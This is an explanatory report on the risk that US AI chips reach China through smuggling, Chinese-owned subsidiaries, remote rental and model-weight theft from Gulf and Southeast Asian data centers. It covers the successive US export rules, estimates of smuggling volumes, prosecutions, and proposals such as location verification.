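# Diversion risk in Gulf AI chip deals and third-country data centers

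## What diversion means, and what US export rules tried to prevent

In export control, diversion means that a controlled product reaches a place or user that the exporting government did not approve. The term is now used more broadly for AI chips, because a company can use a chip remotely without owning it.

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. A large data center may hold tens of thousands of them wired together. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules on where such chips may go. For many destinations, the seller first needs an export license, which is BIS's permission for a given shipment and can carry conditions on security, reporting and use. The end user is whoever ultimately uses the chips, not the distributors, server builders and freight firms that handle them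 on the way. US jurisdiction also covers resale from one foreign country to another and chips that foreign factories make with US technology.

The US government restricts China's access to these chips mainly for military reasons. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) cited China's military modernization, including weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses. The bureau expected China's armed forces to use AI for planning and logistics, electronic warfare and weapons design, and its security services to use it for mass surveillance. Chips are a practical point of control because training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, whereas model designs and code are often public and hard to restrict. The restriction is no longer a flat ban, because since January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)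 has reviewed case by case, under conditions, applications to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200.

### Four routes out of one data center

Suppose a company in a third country (any country other than the United States and China) has lawfully bought 1,000 H100s and installed them in its data center. China could benefit from those chips in four ways.

One kind of diversion is physical, usually by smuggling. The company, or a middleman who never meant to install the servers, ships the chips on to a buyer in China, who then holds and uses them. The shipment is illegal because it needs a BIS license that nobody applied for, and a seller who knew of the plan has broken the law too. An inspector who visits the data center finds empty racks, or serial numbers that do not match the invoices. There are only estimates of how many chips are diverted this way.

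In another case, the chips stay in their racks, but the buyer is a locally registered subsidiary of a Chinese company, which orders the 1,000 chips and runs them itself. The chips never enter China, yet a Chinese company holds and uses them. The headquarters rule applies here because it requires a license for sales to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they operate. An inspector would count 1,000 chips and see nothing wrong, because the evidence of Chinese ownership is in the share register, possibly several shell companies up.

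With remote access, a legitimate third-country company keeps its chips and rents them to a Chinese customer, whose engineers log in from Beijing. For most of the period since 2022, US rules required a license for the chips but not for ordinary commercial rental of them. A November 2026 rule changed that for large volumes. An inspector with the full ownership papers would find everything in order. Only customer records and usage logs would show who was using the chips, and a customer can hide its identity by renting through an intermediary.

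Theft of model weights is a different kind of loss. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. If a US developer runs its best model on the 1,000 chips, a hacker or a bribed technician could copy the weights for China while the chips stay with their lawful holder and user. China would get a model that may have taken far more than 1,000 chips elsewhere to train, though it would still need chips to run it. Hacking and trade-secret laws apply, but the first US export control on weights came only in 2025, and BIS never enforced it. An inspector would find nothing missing, though network logs might show an unusual outflow of data.

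Counting chips is a good check against smuggling but close to useless against the other diversion routes. Some routes are also easier to reverse than others. An operator can cut off a rental customer in an afternoon, but smuggled chips remain useful until they wear out or become obsolete, and copied model weights can be copied again indefinitely.

### The measure, and the controls of 2022 and 2023

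US law measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation (how many binary digits each number has). An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable, since a chip can typically do about twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with a high enough performance density. The H100's TPP is more than three times the higher threshold, and the hypothetical stock of 1,000 H100s has a total TPP of about 15.8 million.

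BIS issued the first controls on October 7, 2022. They required a license to send China advanced chips or much of the equipment for making them, to keep China from buying the chips or easily producing them. Chips bound for Dubai or Kuala Lumpur generally needed no license.

The second round took effect on November 17, 2023. BIS extended the license requirement to more groups of countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia but not Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand. According to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023), BIS also created a worldwide license requirement for controlled chips going to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that this headquarters rule was meant to stop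 such companies from setting up servers in other countries and continuing to train their models there.

The headquarters rule applies when the seller has "knowledge" of where the buyer's parent company is. In a country with no general license requirement, BIS does not review the sale beforehand, so the rule depends on the seller to investigate the buyer's ownership and report the findings honestly. This weakness was much of the case for the next rule.

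### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on January 13, 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, and set May 15 as the compliance date for most of it. The rule required a license to export the most strictly controlled chips to any country, with exceptions based on country, quantity and buyer.

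The countries fell into three groups, which lawyers soon called tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway and ten members of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies there could keep buying chips without a license if they certified that they would not pass them on to outsiders. A data center in France with a Malaysian parent did not qualify, because eligibility depended on headquarters as well as location. Tier 3 was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, where BIS still presumed it would refuse a license. Tier 2 was everyone else, about 120 countries according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025).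 It included the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Singapore, as well as India, Poland and Switzerland.

The numerical limits applied to Tier 2. In the table, the last column divides each TPP figure by the H100's.

| Limit in Tier 2 | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's purchases without a license, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All chips under ordinary licenses in one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
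| The same, if the government gave security assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved national operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. The cap limited how much computing power a single country could leak through smuggling or rental, but it did not prevent anyone from smuggling or renting out any particular chip. At theoretical peak speed, 1,000 H100s would need a little over three years to perform 10^26 operations, the rule's mark for a frontier model, while a country's full allotment of 50,000, in one cluster, would need a little over three weeks. Real clusters run well below peak. BIS also expected the leading developers to multiply their computing power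 every year, so a cluster that counted as large in 2025 would soon be small. Chips that a country lost or resold no longer counted toward its cap, so a theft would have freed room for a replacement.

Approved data center operators could go far beyond the country cap. Chips they installed under their approval did not count against it, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains. The rule split the "validated end user" program, which BIS had opened to data centers in October 2024, into two kinds of approval. Companies from Tier 1 could seek universal status, which covered data centers anywhere outside Tier 3. They could place no more than 25% of their total computing power outside Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any one country there, and US companies had to keep at least half in the United States. A US cloud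 company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put up to 70,000 in the UAE. Companies from Tier 2 could seek national status, one country at a time, under the quarterly limits in the table. BIS set those limits to keep each operator about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters BIS thought the most advanced models would need.

In return the operators accepted conditions, and these dealt with the four routes most directly:

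- Against smuggling, operators had to report every chip by facility twice a year, report thefts within 30 days and open their records and sites to BIS. Applicants for national status had to explain how they could show that chips had not left the country, for example from the time a signal takes to reach a nearby secure server.
- Against Chinese ownership, they had to disclose all but very small Chinese stakes and debts and pass a review of foreign control. The headquarters rule itself carried over.
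- On remote access, they could not train a frontier model in Tier 2, or for a customer from outside Tier 1, without BIS's authorization. Renting out chips to run finished models remained legal.
- To protect weights, they had to meet the US government's "FedRAMP High" security standard, vet staff for ties to Chinese state bodies and limit how fast data could flow out of any system that held a frontier model.

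The remote access condition was the loosest. It would have allowed a Chinese internet company to rent the 1,000 chips from an approved operator to serve a chatbot or train a model below the frontier. If the operator had national status, BIS would at least have seen the customer's name, because such operators had to hand over customer lists.

Several exceptions let ordinary trade continue without a license. Companies could receive chips for development, manufacture or storage, as long as the final customers were outside Tier 3. Another exception covered advanced chips not designed or marketed for data centers. The exception for small orders would have covered the entire hypothetical stock of 1,000 chips. Under it, the manufacturer had to sell directly to the final owner, collect a certificate and notify BIS, but did not need permission. BIS counted purchases by ultimate parent company to stop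 a buyer from splitting orders among subsidiaries. A smuggler using several unrelated shell companies might still have evaded this check.

The last part of the rule required a license to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published its weights) trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS would refuse by default for destinations outside Tier 1, but companies from Tier 1 could still store such weights in their own facilities in Tier 2 if they met the security conditions. Published weights were exempt. So were the weights of any closed model weaker than the best published one, because there would be little reason to steal them. The control also covered models trained abroad on US chips. It made careless storage an offense, though export law can do little more than that to prevent theft.

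### The arguments, and the end of the rule

BIS defended a worldwide license requirement by arguing that some risk of theft or diversion exists everywhere, even with a reliable buyer in an allied country. It pointed to press reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries in places without controls. The headquarters rule already prohibited such purchases without a license, but a worldwide requirement would let BIS see large sales before they happened. BIS also wanted frontier models and the largest clusters to spread in stages, so that the government could study each generation's dangers before the next one left the most secure locations. Foreign customers could still use US models over the internet, because the rule placed no new restriction on that use.

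Nvidia attacked the rule on the day of its release as a threat to American competitiveness. Lawyers complained about how it worked, and ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* predicted a "compliance nightmare" from giving every country the same allocation, "be it India or the Solomon Islands". Governments resented the way the rule ranked countries. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 1, and the European Commission immediately said it was concerned about the restrictions on the other 17. Another worry was that countries short of US chips would turn to Chinese ones. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, says one aim of the later deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia was to keep Gulf infrastructure on US technology.

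The uniform cap is hard to defend as a measure of risk because it ignored a country's size and smuggling record. It would have hurt less than critics implied, since it didn't apply to approved operators. But national status depended on an arrangement between the operator's government and Washington, so a Tier 2 country's largest projects would have needed American political consent. For a government that had thought of itself as a close partner, needing that consent was a greater demotion than the cap.

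The Trump administration agreed with the rule's critics. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, imposed burdensome requirements and downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". It promised a replacement and issued guidance the same day on smuggling tactics and on the possible consequences of letting US chips train or run Chinese models. Such guidance warns companies about existing law but adds no license requirement.

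The text of the rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Because BIS had moved the headquarters rule for the most powerful chips into the same provision as the new worldwide requirement, some exporters wondered whether both had lapsed. BIS answered on May 31, 2026 that the headquarters rule had remained in force throughout, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The formal rescission came on November 19, 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also introduced the license requirement for large-scale remote access and a narrower country list consisting of Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

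## Smuggled chips: the cases and the estimates

Smuggling is the only one of the four routes that moves chips into China, and little of it was visible in 2023. Reporters had found dealers handling tens of chips at a time. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), put the year's total in the hundreds, with a range of 25 to 5,000. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) guessed in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) that the total was in the hundreds, or plausibly the low thousands.

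Both papers, published in October 2023, also address how many chips Chinese buyers could get through large-scale smuggling. Grunewald and Aird estimated what two methods would cost in 2025. In one, many shell companies each place small orders with Nvidia's distributors in third countries and ship the chips on under false labels. In the other, smugglers set up a few real cloud companies as fronts, order in bulk from Nvidia or server makers, and send most of the chips to China. The last column of the table shows how much less computing power per dollar a Chinese buyer would get than other buyers if the smugglers only covered their costs.

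| Forecast for 2025 | Central estimate (chips) | 95% range | Loss of computing power per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders through shell companies | 1,500 | 10 to 190,000 | 20% |
| Bulk orders through cloud fronts | 14,000 | 900 to 210,000 | 3% |
| Overall judgment | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 | |

The costs looked too low to deter anyone. The ranges are very wide because some inputs were close to guesses. For the small orders, Grunewald and Aird assumed that each distributor would sell to 0.3 to 35 shell companies at a time, and that each shell company would buy 10 to 1,000 chips a year.

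### How CNAS reached 140,000 chips

The next CNAS estimate was much higher. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) puts the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000. In 2023, Grunewald and Fist had given even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle in more than 12,500 that year. Their 2025 paper gives four arguments that the trade is large.

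Sellers in China and Hong Kong shipped over $570 million worth of US chips to Russia in 2022 despite sanctions, up from $51 million a year earlier, and penalties were rare. This precedent makes AI chip smuggling likely but is little help in estimating the amount.

Another is demand. In mid-2025 the best banned chip was about seven times as fast for training as the best one that US companies could legally sell to China, and two to three times as fast as the best Chinese one. Only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China had been trained on Chinese chips. This suggests that Chinese companies preferred US chips, but they could often get them legally. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, a slightly weakened version of the H100 that Nvidia could sell to China until late 2023.

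The press reports are stronger evidence. Six news outlets independently found large-scale smuggling, including an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million and another worth $103 million. A Chinese start-up founder guessed that there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country. But the individual deals each involved thousands of chips, so reaching a six-figure total from them requires a good deal of extrapolation.

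Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for single cards. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to every listing gives a total of about 98,000 chips (57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400). This assumes that every listing is genuine and that sellers who gave no figure had as much stock as those who did. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and use it mainly to show that a market exists.

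To get a number for the whole trade, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and collects the results. For small-scale smuggling there are two inputs:

- The number of vendors selling banned chips in China, with a 90% range of 38 to 150. Wall Street Journal reporters had counted about 70, and Grunewald and Fist's own search gave a similar number.
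- The average number of chips each vendor sells, from 17 to 1,000 a month.

The midpoint of these ranges on a logarithmic scale is about 75 vendors selling 130 chips a month each, or 118,000 chips a year, which is close to the published median. Combining the low ends gives about 8,000 chips a year, and combining the high ends gives 1.8 million.

Sales per vendor are the weakest input and account for most of that spread, since they vary by a factor of nearly 60 and the number of vendors by only a factor of four. Grunewald and Fist's tally of press reports suggests average sales of about 200 chips per vendor a year, or 17 a month, which is the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell only 15,000 chips a year. Grunewald and Fist assumed higher sales because reporters had found single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and a few sellers making deals that large can outsell dozens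 of small ones. That assumption is reasonable, but most of the 140,000 estimate depends on it.

Grunewald and Fist assumed that one to ten companies in South and Southeast Asia acted as cloud fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and passing on 40% to 99% of them. These figures are largely guesses about what a front could do without attracting attention. They gave a 75% probability to small-scale smuggling being the only major route, 20% to both routes being major, and 5% to the whole framework being wrong. The fronts therefore mainly raise the top of the estimated range. Grunewald and Fist also admit that they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed and probably understated its difficulties.

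The final estimate for 2024 ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips. On that basis, smuggled chips provided 1% to 40% of the computing power for training AI models that China acquired that year, with a median estimate of 10%. For running finished models, the range is 1% to 30%, with a median of 6%. The rest came from Huawei's chips and about a million Nvidia H20s, weaker chips that were then legal to sell to China, though those quantities are also partly estimates.

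### Epoch AI's higher figure

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of the country's total. That figure is the median, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It is almost five times the CNAS median, but it covers two years and measures computing power, so one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips counts as more than one H100. The table gives both estimates in the same units, with 90% ranges in brackets.

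| | Grunewald and Fist, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.09 million) |
| H100 equivalents | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

The estimates for 2024 alone are close. Most of the remaining gap in computing power exists because Epoch AI assumed that fewer of the chips were older A100s.

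The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the estimates are not fully independent. Epoch AI made one estimate from the resale market inside China and another from chips leaving legitimate supply chains. The resale estimate reused much of the CNAS model, including the ranges for vendors and sales in 2024. The supply-side estimate is more independent. For that one, Epoch AI listed alleged cases covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents, discounted them for false claims and shipments that never arrived, and then scaled up for undetected smuggling. Two cases make up about 90% of the list: a US prosecution over servers made by Super Micro, and press reports of missing chips at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company.

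The estimate depends most on what share of the smuggling is assumed to have been detected. Epoch AI's central assumption was that journalists and prosecutors had found a quarter of the trade, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 H100 equivalents from the alleged cases reached China, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI's supply-side range is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate, which nobody has measured, could account for nearly all of its width.

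Epoch AI then averaged simulated results from the two sides, which narrowed the range and raised its lower end to 290,000. Because the two sides share some cases and probably some errors, that lower end is likely less reliable than it appears.

### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

Super Micro, a California company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang of its Taiwan office and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the servers went from the United States to Taiwan, then to a Southeast Asian company that posed as the end user, and finally to China in unmarked boxes. The defendants allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas to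 deceive Super Micro's own auditors, and later reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection.

The Southeast Asian company spent $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025, and news reports usually give that amount as the value of the scheme. But prosecutors give a figure for diverted goods only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China. The indictment, as Epoch AI quotes it, also alleges that most of the company's servers ended up there.

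Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Super Micro is not a defendant. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and his trial is due in March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. The plea makes it hard to dispute that a scheme existed, but it does not prove that Liaw took part, and no trial has tested the dollar amounts.

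Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over servers containing Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. According to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that 50 servers reached China through Indonesia, 16 went directly and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong, while another 56 never left Taiwan. If the allegations are correct and each server held the usual eight chips, about 590 chips reached China. The defendants include a manager at Nvidia and two people from Super Micro, which says its cooperation led to their arrests.

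Some cases concern chips that may never have reached China. In the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, prosecutors allege that three men sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company for shipment through Thailand. An attempt like this is evidence of demand, but it does not add to the stock of chips in China. One of the firmer figures in Epoch AI's list is fairly small. According to a plea deal in the Hao Global case, 1,776 H100s probably reached China.

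### Nvidia's position

Grunewald and Fist quote Nvidia as saying that it insists customers and partners "strictly adhere to all export control restrictions", and that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". Patel reports that Nvidia also says it cannot see diversion once hardware leaves its authorized channels.

The Super Micro case fits this account fairly well, since the alleged fraud took place further down the supply chain and its targets included the server maker's compliance staff. Nvidia also has reasons to dislike smuggling. Heavy smuggling might lead Washington to ban sales to more countries, and Nvidia could sell the same chips in the US, where demand is strong. But that demand also means Nvidia would lose little by turning away buyers it has doubts about.

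The claim about visibility is harder to accept. Nvidia inspects some customers' sites. In the $120 million case, a Malaysian broker working for the buyer rented data center space to hold the chips temporarily in case Nvidia's staff came to look. The chips went to China some weeks later. Nvidia could have seen the chips in Malaysia, but a single visit could not show where they would go next. In Taiwan, prosecutors call the Nvidia manager a "key figure" who authorized the release of the B300s. If a court agrees, Nvidia's controls failed in that case, though one manager's crime would not show that the company tolerated smuggling. Nvidia told reporters that it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations.

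US law gives sellers little reason to look harder for smuggling, because a company that asks fewer questions runs less legal risk. Criminal penalties apply only to willful violations. BIS can also fine companies that did not know of a violation, but Grunewald and Fist say it is reportedly reluctant to do so.

### Undetected smuggling, and the Gulf

Prosecutions show that large schemes can work for a year or more, but prosecuted cases are not representative of the trade. Investigators find the smugglers who make mistakes or whose partners talk to them, and cases take a long time to become public. Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case long before the indictment, so some smuggling that looks undetected may already be under investigation. One arrest can also expose years of earlier shipments, so Epoch AI assumed a higher detection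 rate than for some other illicit trades.

The resale market provides a partial check on the estimates, because selling these chips is legal inside China and vendors advertise and talk to reporters. But a company that arranges its own imports and never resells the chips would not show up in that market. Epoch AI allows for such imports, with a median of 18% of the total, but that figure is also a guess.

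Epoch AI identifies none of the 12 entries in its list as a Gulf data center, and the routes in the cases above run through East and Southeast Asia. Grunewald and Aird had listed the UAE and Saudi Arabia among ten likely transit countries. The UAE has busy ports and a major air cargo hub, and it had two Nvidia distributors in 2023, while Saudi Arabia had none. When they heard that Washington might require licenses for the region, Grunewald and Aird expected small-scale smuggling to fall by only about 10%, because most of it would go through other countries anyway.

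No Gulf case appears on the list, which is modest evidence that the Gulf has not been a main smuggling route. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the list covers only 2024 and 2025, before the largest planned Gulf data centers could have received most of their chips.

### Inspections, certified sellers and location checks

In 2024 BIS spent about $55 million enforcing all US export controls. One export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald and Fist estimate that three reported smuggling cases alone yielded about $140 million in profit. In 2025 they urged Congress to grant the White House's request to raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million.

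In 2023 CNAS proposed a register of exported chips and random checks, which would let BIS look for smuggling without inspecting every chip. Suppose there are a million controlled chips abroad and smugglers have taken 10,000 of them. Each random check has a 1% chance of finding a chip missing, and the chance that *n* checks all find nothing wrong is 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls to about 10% after 229 checks. About 460 checks a year would therefore give 90% confidence of detecting smuggling on that scale within any six months. CNAS estimated that a full program would cost about $11 million a year.

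The arithmetic works only if inspectors can recognize a missing chip, and the replica servers show how they can be fooled. To address this, CNAS proposed having owners mail a selected chip to a nearby US office at such short notice that nobody could bring it back from China in time. The same problem affects the argument that server racks in Gulf data centers are easy to count, because a count is useful only if someone also checks that the machines are real.

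In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, Harithas proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require sellers to use preapproved shipping firms, which would report consignments that did not arrive. This would make it harder for shell companies to buy from careless resellers. It might not have stopped the alleged Super Micro scheme, in which the buyer ordered directly from the manufacturer and forwarded the servers after receiving them.

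A location check would keep working after delivery. The chip exchanges a signal with a trusted server at a known place, and the server measures the round-trip delay. The signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within four milliseconds can therefore be at most 600 kilometers away, so it cannot be in China. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. Grunewald and Fist think Nvidia could add the feature through a firmware update and owners could use it without revealing other data. A replica server would fail the test if the reply has to come from the particular chip. The check would not stop a Chinese customer from renting chips that stay outside China.

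The Chip Security Act would write such checks into law. The version introduced in May 2025 required location verification within six months. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allowed a year and let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, as Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That choice could decide whether the law has much effect. One option is periodic inspections, but Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that owners could prepare for visits that are not random. Another is a statement from the company, but the Super Micro defendants allegedly falsified such records of who was using the servers.

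The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

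The Chip Security Act's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills lawmakers were considering adding to it. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

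The AI Overwatch Act, the main bill of the three, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would do little to stop smuggling directly, and closing off legal sales could keep demand for smuggled Blackwells high. As of December 4, Congress had not passed the combined defense bill, and congressional leaders were expected to release the text within days.

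## Chinese companies using chips in third-country data centers

A location check would confirm that a chip had stayed in Malaysia even if a Chinese company owned or rented it. Until November 2026, the US headquarters rule required a license to sell the chip to that company, but nobody needed a license to rent it to the company.

This gap predates the chip controls. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power over a network fell outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rental customer gets the results of a computation but not the hardware. Leaving such rentals outside the regulations was sensible for a company renting a few servers for its website, but a customer that trains an AI model on rented chips gets most of what it would have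 wanted the chips for.

### Cases in Southeast Asia

In the week that BIS released its new rule on remote access, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Renting a B300, one of the Blackwell chips, cost $7.19 an hour in the second half of November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, $150 million would pay for about 21 million chip-hours, enough to run about 2,400 chips for one year or 800 for three. Large customers often pay less than the market price, so the deal may have covered more chips.

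Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times. If Speedmatrix has no Chinese parent and bought the chips for its own cloud business, it was allowed to rent them out. But the headquarters rule covers chips that are "for" a company with a Chinese parent, so a purchase made specifically for Alibaba could have needed a license.

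In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking US export rules. He wrote that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably for training. The US bars the sale of the GB300, a Blackwell product, to Chinese companies. Acquiring the servers without a license would have broken the rules, but renting them from a Thai owner would not have, under opinions BIS gave in 2009 and 2014. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

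The most serious allegations concern Megaspeed, a Singaporean data center company that Nvidia supplied. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips. Press reports of missing chips at Megaspeed are one of the two largest entries in Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling. Nvidia said in October 2025 that its own inquiry had given it no reason to believe Megaspeed had diverted its products.

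Megaspeed's chips may have gone to China or stayed in Southeast Asia, where renting them to Chinese customers was legal at the time. If Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, its purchases needed a license either way. Where the chips went also affects the smuggling estimates. If the supposedly missing chips are running in Southeast Asian data centers, Epoch AI's list would become much shorter, and China's rented computing power might be larger than it seemed.

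### Could Chinese subsidiaries buy chips after May 2025?

For about a year, some exporters had reason to think that Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia could buy the chips. The confusion arose because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which by then contained the headquarters rule for the most powerful chips.

Under that reading, a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia would have needed a license for a weaker class of chips but not for an H100, because BIS had left the headquarters rule for the weaker chips where it was. BIS can hardly have intended this, but the announcement left room for the reading, and BIS took more than a year to correct it. The question made little difference in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, where shipments had needed a license since 2023 regardless of the buyer.

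The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the correction on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), confirming that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. BIS explained that its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had only ever covered chips for companies without a parent in China, Macau, or another arms-embargoed country.

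BIS was more lenient about chips already in place. "Bona fide" data center operators who otherwise complied with the regulations could continue to use, store, service or dispose of them "until further notice". The guidance did not declare past sales legal, and it referred companies to the procedure for disclosing their own violations. It also gave no estimate of how many chips Chinese subsidiaries had bought. Trump administration officials had by then spent months examining whether companies had used the loophole, according to ChinaTechNews.com.

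### The rule of November 19, 2026

The guidance did not restrict rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of that gap with an interim final rule that took effect immediately but remains open to public comment until January 19, 2027. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

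The rule requires a license to export, re-export or transfer AI chips when the party doing so knows the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Rental alone does not require a license. BIS reviews applications case by case, with no stated presumption of denial.

The threshold equals about 758 H100s. A B200, a Blackwell chip, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. The threshold therefore equals about 333 B200s, which would fit in five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, gives similar figures of 750 and 330.

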